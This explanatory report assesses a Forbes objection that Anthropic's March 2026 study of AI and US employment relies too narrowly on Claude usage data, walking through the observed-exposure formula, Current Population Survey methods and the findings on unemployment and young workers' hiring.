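# The Forbes critique of Anthropic's March 2026 labor study: can data from Claude alone show how AI affects jobs?

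## The Forbes objection and the study it addresses

Anthropic is an American AI company best known for Claude, a family of large language models. These are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions, write prose and code, and carry out tasks on a computer. On March 5, 2026, the company released *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study of US employment by two of its economists (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026). They introduced a measure called observed exposure, which scores occupations by how much of their work a language model could do and how much of it people already use Claude for. An article in Forbes objected that records of Claude use are too narrow to support conclusions about the whole labor market.

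Massenkoff and McCrory wanted to find out whether AI had begun to put Americans out of work, and to have a method in place before the answer became obvious. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) described the project as an early-warning system for a possible collapse in white-collar jobs. Economists have a poor record with such warnings, as Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge in their introduction. One well-known estimate classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate. Even with hindsight, researchers disagree about how industrial robots affected employment and how many jobs trade with China eliminated.

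Slow changes are hard to see in national totals. Unemployment jumped within weeks when COVID-19 arrived, and the cause was plain. AI may spread over years, as the internet did, while trade policy and the business cycle push the same figures up and down. Economists therefore often compare workers whose jobs AI could affect a great deal with workers whose jobs it barely affects. Both groups live through the same recessions and tariffs, so if the first group starts to do worse relative to the second, AI becomes a plausible explanation, though never the only one, since the groups differ in other ways too. The comparison depends on sorting the workers correctly.

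### Exposure and the data behind it

An exposure measure sorts occupations by scoring how relevant AI is to their work. Researchers usually build the score from individual tasks. For example, AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so a teacher is less exposed than someone who can do their entire job remotely.

A high score does not mean that the job will disappear. If programmers suddenly work twice as fast, their employer might cut the team, or might keep everyone and produce more software. Massenkoff and McCrory do call their measure one of "AI displacement risk", which suggests job loss more strongly than "exposure" does. Only employment data can show whether exposed workers actually lose their jobs.

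The study takes its list of tasks from O*NET, a US government database that breaks around 800 occupations down into tasks. For each task, it uses a 2023 rating by Tyna Eloundou and co-authors of whether a language model could, in theory, make the task at least twice as fast. Eloundou and co-authors rated the task of authorizing drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies as fully exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory had never observed Claude doing this task, but they think the rating is right. A task that a model could speed up may still stay with people because the law requires it, the work needs particular software, or someone has to check the result.

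Because of gaps like this, the study adds a third source, which records what people use AI for. This data comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets in which Anthropic tracks the use of Claude across hundreds of occupations and distinguishes people who collaborate with the model from people who delegate to it. For the January 2026 report, Anthropic drew on anonymized transcripts from Claude.ai, the website where a person types to the model, and from its API (application programming interface), through which a customer's own software sends requests to Claude and receives the answers without anyone typing. A retailer that has Claude answer thousands of customer emails overnight would normally use the API. The difference between the two sources of transcripts matters to the study because observed exposure gives more weight to work that Claude does by itself than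 to work that a person does with its help.

None of these three sources records who has a job. For that, Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Unemployed respondents report their previous job, so they can be matched to an exposure score. The survey also follows the same people from one month to the next, so it shows when someone starts a new job. However, as TechInformed noted in an account of the study, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts people as unemployed only if they are actively looking for work. A graduate who gives up the search and goes back to school is not counted as unemployed.

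### What the study found

According to Massenkoff and McCrory, actual use of AI is far below what is technically possible. In computer and mathematical occupations, a language model could in theory help with 94% of tasks, while Claude usage covered 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers were also near the top, at 67%. The score was zero for 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, because their tasks rarely appeared in the data. Just before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more on average than the zero-exposure group, and they were more likely to be women and to hold graduate degrees. Unemployment in the two groups has followed a similar path since then, with no systematic increase among the most exposed. The one sign of trouble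 was that people aged 22 to 25 had become less likely to start jobs in the most exposed occupations, a result that was only just statistically significant.

Massenkoff and McCrory also compared their scores with BLS projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of additional observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower. The theoretical ratings alone showed no such relationship, which suggests that the Claude records add some information about future job growth. This support is thin, because the relationship is slight and, as Massenkoff and McCrory note in their introduction, past BLS projections have been little more informative than a straight line drawn through earlier trends.

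Press accounts described the study differently. Axios stressed the "limited evidence" that AI has affected unemployment so far. A day later, Fortune (2026) presented the study as a warning that AI could make "whole swathes of work" obsolete. The study discusses a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" as a hypothetical, not a prediction. In that scenario, unemployment among the most exposed workers would double from 3% to 6%, an increase that, according to the study, its method should be able to detect.

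On March 8, Anthropic corrected the study's chart of young people's job starts, which had the labels for the two groups swapped, TechInformed reported. Anyone who relied on the chart in the first three days would have concluded that hiring had slowed in the jobs AI does not touch. The correction did not change the study's stated findings, and they had changed little by July, when Fortune (2026) reported that McCrory still saw no divergence in the employment data, while acknowledging softer hiring of young workers in exposed roles.

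### The objection and its four claims

Forbes argues that a measure based solely on Claude usage is too narrow to capture the effects of AI across the economy, so the study cannot establish what AI is doing to jobs, hiring or wages. This account is based on a summary of the article, not its full text, so it includes no further arguments or evidence from Forbes. 404 Media also objected to extrapolating from a single tool.

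The thesis combines a statement about the data with a judgment about how typical those data are, and then draws conclusions about what the study can show. Some of this could be right and the rest wrong, so it helps to separate four claims:

1. The measure rests solely on Claude usage.
2. Claude usage does not represent AI use at large.
3. The study therefore cannot show effects on jobs and hiring.
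4. It cannot show effects on wages.

The claim about the data source is correct for one of the measure's three ingredients, the usage data, which come entirely from Claude, as The Decoder pointed out in its report on the study. If an insurance company handles its claims with a model from OpenAI or Google, that work does not appear in Anthropic's records. The other two ingredients, the task list and the theoretical ratings, do not depend on Claude usage, so "solely" is an overstatement. But they cannot make up for missing usage data, because a task counts only if a language model can speed it up and enough people already use Claude for it at work. If everyone does a feasible task with a rival product, the task adds nothing to the occupation's score.

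Even with a small market share, Claude usage can be typical of AI use at large if Claude's users bring it roughly the same mix of work that other people bring to other systems. A poll of a thousand people can describe a country quite well for the same reason. If the mix differs, Claude data could mislead even if its market share were large. Whether it differs is an empirical question, but there is an obvious reason for concern. Massenkoff and McCrory themselves remark that people use Claude extensively for coding, and computer programmers come out at the top of their ranking. That result might reflect how AI is used at work in general, or only how Anthropic's customers use it.

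Anthropic sometimes describes data on Claude use as if they covered AI use in general. On its page for the Economic Index, Anthropic says that the index reveals "the shape of AI adoption across the world", although the data describe how people use Claude. In the study, Anthropic likewise says that AI is far from its theoretical capability and gives the example that Claude covers 33% of computer and mathematical tasks. The objection is strong here because the 33% excludes use of other companies' systems. The figure therefore probably understates how much of this work people already do with AI, which makes the gap between what AI could do and what people use it for look wider than it is.

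The results on jobs and hiring, by contrast, come from the CPS, which covers workers regardless of which AI system their employer uses, if any. If a bank replaces some of its clerks with a rival's chatbot, those clerks still appear in the survey as unemployed if they are looking for work. Claude usage affects only whether they are classed as highly exposed, unexposed, or part of the large middle group that the main comparison leaves out. Narrow usage data can therefore distort the employment results by putting people in the wrong group, and the size of the distortion depends on how many people are misplaced and what happened to them. This step is missing before the word "therefore" in the claim. Misclassifying workers might blur a real effect without hiding it altogether.

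The term "economy-wide" raises a separate difficulty. A comparison between two groups can show only a difference between them. Massenkoff and McCrory say they would not attribute a rise in unemployment to AI if it were equal for programmers and cooks. So if AI reduced employment everywhere at once, say by weakening consumer spending, their main estimate could stay near zero while the total number of jobs fell. Complete records from every AI company would not remove this limit. It is a good reason to doubt that the study can measure AI's total effect on employment, and a stronger one than the reliance on Claude.

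The objection is right that the study doesn't estimate how AI has affected wages, but it is again mostly wrong about why. The two groups' earnings already differed by 47% before ChatGPT existed, so neither ChatGPT nor anything that came after it could have caused that difference. Massenkoff and McCrory focused on unemployment because they think it captures economic harm most directly, since an unemployed person wants a job and has not found one. That choice leaves out workers who keep their jobs but go years without a raise. The 47% figure comes from earnings data in the CPS, so nothing about Claude prevents a similar comparison of pay, though any mistakes in sorting workers into the two groups would also affect that comparison.

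Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge at the outset that their approach "won't capture every channel through which AI could reshape the labor market". That caveat covers the case in which AI affects all workers alike, and arguably pay as well, but not the possibility that Claude usage is unrepresentative. In their closing discussion, they list newer usage data from Anthropic, feasibility ratings that reflect better models than those of early 2023, and a closer look at recent graduates entering exposed fields as possible improvements, but they do not list usage data from other AI companies.

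## How observed exposure is calculated

An occupation's observed exposure score depends on data from Claude. To calculate it, Massenkoff and McCrory decide whether AI already covers each of the occupation's tasks and give each task a weight. They then average the weights over the whole job, so a task that fills half the working day counts more than one that comes up once a month.

### From tasks to a score

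A task counts only if it is feasible for a language model. Massenkoff and McCrory judge this by β, a 2023 rating by Eloundou and co-authors. It is 1 if a language model alone could halve the time a task takes, 0.5 if it could do so only with extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. Any task with a β of at least 0.5 passes, and the rating makes no further difference, so a task that needs extra software counts as much as one that doesn't.

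People must also already use Claude for the task at work. The usage data come from August and November 2025 and combine work-related conversations on Claude.ai with first-party API traffic, which is requests customers send directly to Anthropic rather than through another company's cloud service. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) gives the full formula. For privacy and reliability, a task needs at least 100 observations, or about one in 40,000 records.

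Once a task passes the threshold, the number of records no longer matters, so a task with 100 records counts as much as one with 100,000. More coding on Claude therefore doesn't change programmers' score once the coding tasks have passed, unless it also changes how much of the work Claude does by itself. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, describe the measure differently, as the feasibility ratings weighted by each occupation's share of Claude conversations. If it worked that way, a surge in coding would keep raising programmers' score.

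That last point determines the weight, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Anthropic has Claude sort conversations into five patterns of use, which *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes. Use is augmentative when a person asks Claude to check their work, explain something, or refine a draft over several exchanges. It is automated when the person hands over the task and makes at most small corrections. A task that people do only in augmentative ways gets a weight of 0.5, and a task they always hand over gets 1.

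In symbols, the score of task i is

rᵢ = αᵢ if Uᵢ ≥ 100 and βᵢ ≥ 0.5, and rᵢ = 0 otherwise,

where the weight is

αᵢ = ½ + ½ × (Cᵢ × aᵢ + Pᵢ) / (Cᵢ + Pᵢ).

The observed exposure of occupation k is then

Rₖ = Σ(wᵢ × rᵢ) / Σwᵢ.

Here Cᵢ is the number of work-related Claude.ai conversations about the task, aᵢ is the share of them that are automated, and Pᵢ is the number of API requests for the task. Uᵢ is total work-related use, Cᵢ plus Pᵢ. βᵢ is the feasibility rating, and wᵢ is the estimated fraction of working time that the task takes. The sums run over all tasks in the occupation.

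The formula includes all of Pᵢ in the numerator, so it counts every API request as automated. But when Anthropic classified traffic from August 2025, only about 70% of API requests fitted the automated patterns, compared with 40% of conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*. The formula gives a task done entirely through the API a weight of 1, while using the 70% figure would give it 0.85. This simplification probably matters most for customer service representatives, whose main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic.

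The March formula also doesn't account for how well Claude does the work, so failed attempts count as much as successful ones. When Anthropic calculated job exposure in its January 2026 report, it gave less weight to tasks at which Claude often failed.

### A worked example

Imagine a clerk at an insurance broker whose job consists of four tasks.

| Task | Share of working time | Feasible for a language model? | Claude use at work | Weight | Points added |
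|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering claims in a database | 40% | Yes | Automated | 1 | 40 |
| Writing to customers | 30% | Yes | Augmentative | 0.5 | 15 |
| Summarizing policy documents | 20% | Yes | Below the threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Greeting visitors | 10% | No | None | 0 | 0 |

The clerk's observed exposure is 55%. Suppose that clerks do summarize policy documents with AI, but use another company's chatbot, so Anthropic has no record of it. A measure that covered every AI tool would give the task a weight of 0.5 and add 10 points, for a total of 65%. If the other company's system wrote the summaries without anyone's help, the total would be 75%. Mouchel and colleagues suspect that something like this happens with legal professionals, who often rely on specialized services.

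Gaps in the data can also make a score too high. For example, Anthropic's records might contain 1,000 API requests to enter claims, while other clerks enter 1,000 claims by working alongside a rival chatbot. If both were counted, only half of the use would be automated, so the task's weight would fall from 1 to 0.75 and it would add 30 points instead of 40. With the 10 points for the summaries, the clerk's score would return to 55%. The two errors cancel only because of the numbers chosen here, but the example shows that adding other companies' data would not necessarily raise every score.

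A task is also less likely to be left out than the example might suggest. The records do not identify the user's occupation, so the summaries would pass the threshold if people in any line of work had brought that task to Claude often enough. A rival could have most of the market for a task without affecting the task's score, as long as at least one Claude record in 40,000 concerned it.

### Which inputs depend on Claude

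Of the study's three data sources, only the usage records come from Claude. The feasibility ratings, in the version that Mouchel and colleagues describe, came from GPT-4, a model made by Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. But the formula also uses the time that each task takes, and according to Mouchel and colleagues, Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate this. These estimates can make a large difference. For example, *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) calculates that AI could greatly speed up 37% of an actuary's tasks, but that those tasks take up 89% of an actuary's time. For their own index, Mouchel and colleagues instead derive the time shares from surveys in which workers report how often they do each task. The objection in Forbes is about usage data, so it does not cover the time estimates, but they also make the measure depend on Anthropic's model.

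Most feasible tasks score zero because they see too little Claude use to count. Of the 17,992 distinct tasks in Anthropic's published file, 1,354 (about 7.5%) score above zero. Mouchel and colleagues drew a test sample in which 1,863 tasks were feasible, with a β of at least 0.5. Only 257 of these scored above zero, so about six in seven feasible tasks had too little Claude use to count.

The β ratings could not have replaced the usage data either. Someone using β to guess which of two feasible tasks had enough Claude use, when only one did, would be right about 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

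As Yu (2026) rightly warns in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, the measure is "not simply observed adoption". A task with a β of 0 scores zero even if someone uses Claude for it all day. The score combines use with a judgment about feasibility, so the name "observed exposure" is somewhat misleading.

The formula would work with data from any AI company. In a footnote, Massenkoff and McCrory say their measure can "readily incorporate other usage data". One possible source is the national survey used in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which links workers' use of generative AI to their tasks without relying on one company's records. Massenkoff and McCrory also tested alternatives to many of the judgment calls in their method, such as how much use is "significant" and how much more automated use should count, and the ranking of jobs hardly changed. This is reassuring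 about the formula, but none of the alternatives they list replaces Claude's data with another company's, so the tests don't address Forbes's criticism.

### How to read the scores

Customer service representatives have the second-highest score, 70.1%, after computer programmers, according to figures that The Decoder reproduced. Augmentative use counts half as much as automated use, so a score is not the share of a job that people already do with Claude. The 33% score for computer and mathematical occupations could mean that tasks with enough Claude use take up anywhere from 33% of working time, if all of that use is automated, to 66%, if none of it is.

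No job can score above 50% without some automated use. For programmers to reach 75%, at least about half of the recorded use of their tasks must be automated, even if Claude covers every task in their working day. They therefore rank highest because of both how people use Claude for coding and how many coding tasks they bring to it.

The half weight also accounts for part of the gap between that 33% and the 94% that is theoretically feasible. Massenkoff and McCrory expect the observed area on their chart to "grow to cover" the theoretical one. Romero (2026), in *Anthropic’s New AI Report Accidentally Reveals an Industry-Sized Weak Spot*, doubts this and suggests that the gap may show the limits of AI rather than its room to grow. But with the half weight, the score would be only 47% if people used Claude for all of the feasible work, but always as a helper. It could reach 94% only if they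 handed over every feasible task completely.

At the other end, the 30% of workers with zero exposure are in occupations where every task fails at least one condition. Yu averaged Anthropic's task scores without the time estimates and ranked occupations by how dull, dirty and dangerous their working conditions are. The average score was 0.205 in the lowest-ranked quarter of occupations and 0.012 in the highest. Scores are higher for clean, mostly indoor work, roughly as one would expect of a technology that handles text.

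### Is the feasibility rating out of date?

The ratings describe a language model of early 2023. A task received a β of 1 only if the model could halve the time it took, using no more than 2,000 words of input and no information about recent events. Current systems search the web and operate ordinary office software. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that the 2023 ratings have nevertheless become a central input to the debate about the future of work.

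The β scores are also speculative. GPT-4 rated each task without any evidence about it or the workplace, as Mouchel and colleagues note, though Yu mentions that the dataset also includes human ratings. Assigning a β of 0.5 requires guessing about software that may not exist. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico had three advanced models apply the same instructions to identical tasks. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. In Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the researchers call the approach "circular" because the technology being studied is also used to measure its own reach.

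These are serious problems for anyone who uses the ratings alone. They affect observed exposure less, because the usage condition removes many of the errors. If GPT-4 rated a task too high but nobody uses Claude for it, the task still scores zero. A β of 0 for a task that AI can now do well is more worrying, because that task scores zero however much people use Claude for it.

Massenkoff and McCrory provide a rough check on how common that is. Across four earlier Economic Index reports, tasks with a β of 0 accounted for 3% of Claude usage, and tasks with a β of 1 for 68%. They describe the remaining 97% as a share of the tasks observed, but their chart caption makes clear that it is a share of usage. Only about 55% of all tasks have a β of 0.5 or 1, so the ratings predict fairly well where use will occur, though not which feasible tasks will attract it. The 3% may still be spread over many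 tasks in occupations that few Claude users work in, where a dated rating would do the most harm.

Errors in the other direction remain when people use Claude for a task that it does not speed up much. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate the tasks again, using recent news and research as evidence. Among 1,288 tasks with a positive observed exposure score, the models' average rating put 159, or 12%, in the unexposed category. Most of these 159 tasks involve some drafting or paperwork that Claude can help with, but most of the time goes into other work. The seven models were unanimous on only 46 tasks, so the 159 positive scores may not all be mistakes.

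The age of the ratings matters more for the theoretical figures, such as the 94%. New ratings could lower these figures as well as raise them. In the version of the index that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to match Claude usage, the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89, while the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. Without that adjustment, average exposure across occupations fell from 0.345 to 0.297. The newer models rated more tasks as ones AI can speed up on its own, but were much less likely to count speedups that depend on software nobody has built yet.

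### Is a job more than a sum of tasks?

Economists have treated occupations as bundles of tasks since at least 2003, when David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used the idea to explain which work computers replace. The sociologist Antonio Casilli rejects this approach in *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI* because, he argues, jobs are more than a sum of tasks. He was criticizing a 2025 Stanford paper on young workers, which also drew on the Anthropic Economic Index, but his argument applies equally to Massenkoff and McCrory's study.

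Part of his complaint is that a prompt does not show the user's profession, since people who are not editors or translators also ask chatbots to edit or translate text. OpenAI's data offers some evidence for this. According to Yin and Ogut, Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of chats in that data were classified under the task of editing written materials or documents, although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include it.

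The threshold limits how much such chats can distort observed exposure, since thousands of them add no more than a hundred would. Workers can also be exposed to AI without using it themselves. If a marketing department translates its own brochures with Claude, a translator may lose the commission. But if the brochures would otherwise have stayed in English, the same use makes translators look more exposed than they are.

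Casilli's broader point is harder to answer. Two jobs could each consist of two equally long tasks. In the first job, Claude does one task entirely by itself and isn't used for the other. In the second job, people do both tasks with Claude's help. Both jobs score 50%, but an employer might respond to them very differently.

Massenkoff and McCrory cite work by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which AI may affect employment only once it has reached every task in a job, because the tasks depend on one another. They also cite Menaka Hampole and co-authors, who argue that exposure reduces demand for workers on average, but that this can be offset if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. For example, a salesperson who no longer has to file expense reports has more time for customers. Massenkoff and McCrory chose the simple average, assuming that AI will first affect the workers with the highest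 average exposure. In a review of newer methods, the AI company Cohere (2026) reports that the order in which exposed tasks occur matters as much as their number, and that accounting for order changes which occupations look most at risk.

The simple average may therefore put some occupations in the wrong place. More usage data would not fix this, because the two jobs with a score of 50% would still look the same even with complete records from every AI company.

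## How the study measured unemployment and hiring

Massenkoff and McCrory used observed exposure only to sort workers into groups. They used the Current Population Survey, which Anthropic has no part in, to see whether those workers lost jobs or found new ones.

### The survey

The US Census Bureau conducts the survey for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Interviewers collect information each month on about 105,000 people aged 16 and older, according to the BLS methods handbook *Current Population Survey*. The Census Bureau samples addresses from the whole country, so someone who uses ChatGPT at work, or no AI at all, is as likely to be included as someone who uses Claude.

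Anyone who did at least one hour of paid work during the survey week counts as employed. To count as unemployed, a person must have no work, be available to start, and have actively looked for a job in the past four weeks. Sending out a résumé counts as actively looking, but just reading job ads does not. People on temporary layoff who are waiting to return don't have to search. Anyone else without a job is outside the labor force and is not included in the unemployment rate, which is the number of unemployed people divided by the total number of employed and unemployed people.

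Interviewers also ask employed people for their current occupation and unemployed people for their last one. The survey has its own list of occupations, which is generally less detailed than the standard federal list and changed in January 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey*. Massenkoff and McCrory matched the survey's occupations to those in O*NET using a conversion table by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag. Several O*NET occupations with different scores can share one survey code, so some workers would have an imprecise score even if Anthropic had usage records from every AI company.

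### Comparing two groups over time

Just before ChatGPT's release, 17.4% of the most exposed workers had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5% of the zero-exposure group. Comparing only the two groups' current unemployment rates would mix any effect of AI with older differences like this one.

Economists often address this problem with difference-in-differences, a method that measures how much the gap between two groups changed after an event. The unemployment rates in this table are invented.

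| Group | Before the event | After the event | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed | 3.0% | 4.5% | +1.5 |
| Zero exposure | 5.0% | 5.5% | +0.5 |
| Difference between the two changes | | | +1.0 |

The zero-exposure group's rate rose by half a point, perhaps because the economy weakened. The method assumes that the most exposed group would have had the same half-point rise without AI, and treats the remaining 1 point as the effect. In symbols, the estimate is

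D = (E₁ − E₀) − (Z₁ − Z₀),

where E is the unemployment rate of the exposed group, Z is the rate of the zero-exposure group, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. It doesn't matter that one group started at 3% and the other at 5%, because only the changes enter the formula.

The method's weak point is its assumption that, without AI, unemployment in both groups would have moved in parallel. This assumption can fail, as it did during the pandemic. In 2020, unemployment rose much more among the less exposed workers, who are more likely to have jobs that they must do in person. A comparison that used 2020 as the "before" period would therefore show unemployment falling more among them than among the exposed workers. The formula would then give a positive number, as if AI had harmed the exposed workers, but the difference would come from the reopening of restaurants and other in-person workplaces.

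Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with those who had zero exposure, and left out the 45% in between. Their data start in 2016, so they cover both groups before, during and after the pandemic. The study used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the dividing date. Because ChatGPT is an OpenAI product, the comparison tests the effects of language models in general, even though the study used Claude data to assign workers to the groups.

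### The unemployment result

After ChatGPT's release, unemployment among the most exposed workers rose slightly relative to that of less exposed workers, but the change was too small to distinguish from zero. Because the survey covers only part of the population, a change of this size could easily come from chance in who was sampled.

Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that the smallest effect on unemployment the study could detect is about 1 percentage point, though they call this a ballpark figure that will change as new data arrive. They derive it from the confidence interval, the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. The most exposed group has an unemployment rate of about 3%, so a rise of 1 point would increase the number out of work by about a third. Because the group makes up a quarter of workers, it would also add roughly a quarter of a point to the national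 rate. The study is therefore good evidence against a white-collar slump that doubles unemployment among exposed workers, but it could miss a rise of half a point.

A very large effect would be obvious without an exposure measure. If employers laid off the entire most exposed tenth of the workforce, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would rise from 3% to 43%, and the national rate would rise from 4% to 13%. The comparison is most useful for effects that are large enough to stand out from the noise in the survey but too small to notice in the national rate.

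Massenkoff and McCrory varied the cutoff for the exposed group from the top half of workers to the top 5%. In every case the estimated effect on unemployment was flat or negative, meaning that exposed workers did no worse or slightly better. They also looked separately at people aged 22 to 25, and they replaced the survey answers with Department of Labor data on people claiming unemployment insurance. Neither change revealed a clear effect. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one arbitrary cutoff or on errors in the survey. However, they all use the same Claude-based scores, so they cannot show whether those scores are right.

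The main estimate calls for caution partly because it averages over the whole period since November 2022, when hardly any employers were using language models. An effect that began in late 2025 would have little influence on that average. Fairlie and Wu suggest in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) that 2026 may be the first year in which enough people use AI at work for its effects on new graduates to be detectable. Massenkoff and McCrory partly address the averaging problem by also plotting the gap over time, which would show a sharp recent rise even if the average barely changed.

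### Why look at unemployment first?

Other researchers have looked for AI's effects in job postings, employment, or the mix of occupations across the economy. Massenkoff and McCrory argue that a fall in postings or employment does not necessarily call for a government response, because openings in a related occupation may make up for it. If AI does serious harm, they expect that most of the people it displaces will spend some time looking for other work, so unemployment will rise.

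This is a sensible argument for experienced workers who lose their jobs, but some of them will not show up as unemployed for long. Suppose a programmer loses her job and can find only a few shifts a week as a bartender. She counts as employed from her first paid hour. She also moves into the comparison group, because bartenders have an observed exposure of zero. The survey identifies part-time workers who want full-time work but cannot find it, but the unemployment rate does not separate them from other employed people.

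Unemployment may also react late. Fairlie and Wu, citing earlier research, say that companies may respond to new technology by hiring fewer people before they lay anyone off. That is a problem for a project meant to give early warning, because the first people affected may never have worked in the exposed occupation.

The survey's rule about the last job makes this problem worse. *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Tyler Atkinson and Shane Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, gives the example of a computer science graduate who can't find work as a programmer because companies have adopted AI. The survey records the graduate's most recent job as their occupation. If that was a summer job washing dishes, the graduate counts as an unemployed dishwasher. Unemployment caused by AI is then counted in the zero-exposure group, which makes exposed workers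 look better off by comparison. A graduate who has never had a job has no occupation in the data and belongs to neither group. For this reason, Atkinson and Yamco decided not to use the occupations of unemployed people to measure exposure.

This is a stronger objection to the unemployment result than the one in Forbes, at least for young people, because better usage data would not resolve it. Even with perfect usage records for every AI system in the country, nobody could tell from someone's previous job as a dishwasher that they had hoped to become a programmer.

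Atkinson and Yamco used the same survey, but measured exposure with Eloundou and co-authors' ratings instead of Claude data. They found that the most exposed occupations' share of employment among people aged 20 to 24 fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. This age group makes up only about 9% of the labor force. Even if everyone missing from those jobs had become unemployed, the unemployment hidden in this way would have added only about 0.1 percentage points to the national rate, which is small for the country but could still be serious for the graduates concerned.

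Grouping people by education instead of occupation also avoids the problem. Fairlie and Wu used the survey to follow people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left school, whatever job they had held before. They compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers, and recent graduates with both older graduates and young people without a degree. They found no statistically significant increase in relative unemployment. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't actively searching raised the graduates' rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but there was still no significant relative increase in the summer of 2026. This makes a large hidden rise in graduate unemployment unlikely, though the group includes nurses and teachers as well as aspiring programmers, so the average could hide problems in a few occupations.

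### Fewer young people starting exposed jobs

Massenkoff and McCrory also measured hiring directly, because unemployment could miss people entering the labor market. They could do this because households stay in the survey for four consecutive months, leave it for eight, and return for another four, as the Census Bureau explains. If a 23-year-old has a job in April that she did not have in March, the researchers can count a job start and see which occupation she entered, without needing to know her previous job.

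Massenkoff and McCrory calculated the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a job each month in each group of occupations. The share held steady at about 2% for zero-exposure occupations. For the most exposed occupations, it began to fall behind in 2024 and dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, job starts in exposed occupations were 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. Job starts among workers over 25 showed no such fall. Massenkoff and McCrory corrected the chart's labels in the March 8 version but did not change the 14% estimate.

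The survey covers about 105,000 people a month, and those aged 20 to 24 are about 9% of the labor force, so it includes fewer than 10,000 workers in their early twenties. A change of half a percentage point in that group represents fewer than 50 people. Combining several years of data makes the estimate more reliable than any single month's, but a modest number of errors could still matter. Massenkoff and McCrory warn that surveys may measure job changes less accurately than other things. For example, one member of a household can answer for the others, and a parent may not know exactly when a son changed jobs.

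Even if the fall is real, it doesn't mean that 14% of these young people are out of work. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that those who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones, or gone back to school. Someone who becomes an electrician instead of a data entry keyer reduces job starts in exposed occupations without being unemployed. The data don't show whether that change was a disappointment or a good decision.

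AI may not have caused the fall either. *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that McCrory argued in a July essay that since 2022 the United States has had its largest labor market slowdown on record outside a recession. Employers have been hiring little and firing little, which hurts people at the start of their careers first. This would explain why the fall appears only among the young. It is less clear why the slowdown would affect exposed occupations and leave the others steady at 2%. One possible explanation is that hiring slowed mainly in office work, for reasons unrelated to AI. Atkinson and Yamco also found that fewer young people were entering exposed occupations, with no increase in layoffs, but they caution that another factor connected with exposure, such as education, could be responsible.

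Their study helps answer one part of the Forbes objection. They used no Claude data and measured exposure, age groups and job entry somewhat differently, yet found a similar pattern among young workers. The hiring result is therefore unlikely to be just a product of who uses Claude. However, both studies rely on the same survey and on ratings by Eloundou and co-authors, so they could share some errors.

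### Relative and economy-wide effects

Both the unemployment and the hiring estimates are relative. To see what this excludes, suppose that AI raises unemployment by 2 percentage points in both groups, from 3% to 5% among the most exposed and from 5% to 7% in the zero-exposure group. The estimate is

D = (5 − 3) − (7 − 5) = 0.

Unemployment has risen by 2 points in both groups, so the method shows no effect. This is by design, because an ordinary recession could produce the same figures. Massenkoff and McCrory reason that current AI leaves many tasks untouched, so an equal rise across all occupations probably has another cause.

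However, the effects of AI on exposed workers could spread to the workers they are compared with. Programmers who lose their jobs may apply for work in bars and restaurants, where they compete with people who have never used a chatbot. They may also eat out less, so restaurants need fewer cooks. In both cases, the comparison group no longer reliably shows what would have happened without AI, and the estimate of AI's harm is too low. Spillovers can also hide benefits. If AI makes companies more productive and they pass the savings on to customers, who then spend more in restaurants, the estimate will not count the new jobs for cooks as a benefit of AI.

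National figures are evidence against the bleakest version of this scenario. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment, according to a Fortune article about McCrory's essay (Lichtenberg, 2026). AI can't have caused a large rise in unemployment across all occupations unless something else lowered it by nearly as much. But AI could still have raised unemployment by a few tenths of a point without the increase being detectable in the national rate or the comparison between groups.

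A relative effect can also be large while the total effect is small. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. It did find that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Such a gap can appear without anyone losing a job if employment in exposed occupations stays the same while it grows elsewhere.

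### The missing wage results

Because the study has no wage results, it can miss losses among people who stay in work. For example, if AI lets less experienced people do a translator's work, the translator may keep her job but have to accept lower rates. Neither of the study's outcomes would show this loss, because she hasn't become unemployed or started a new job.

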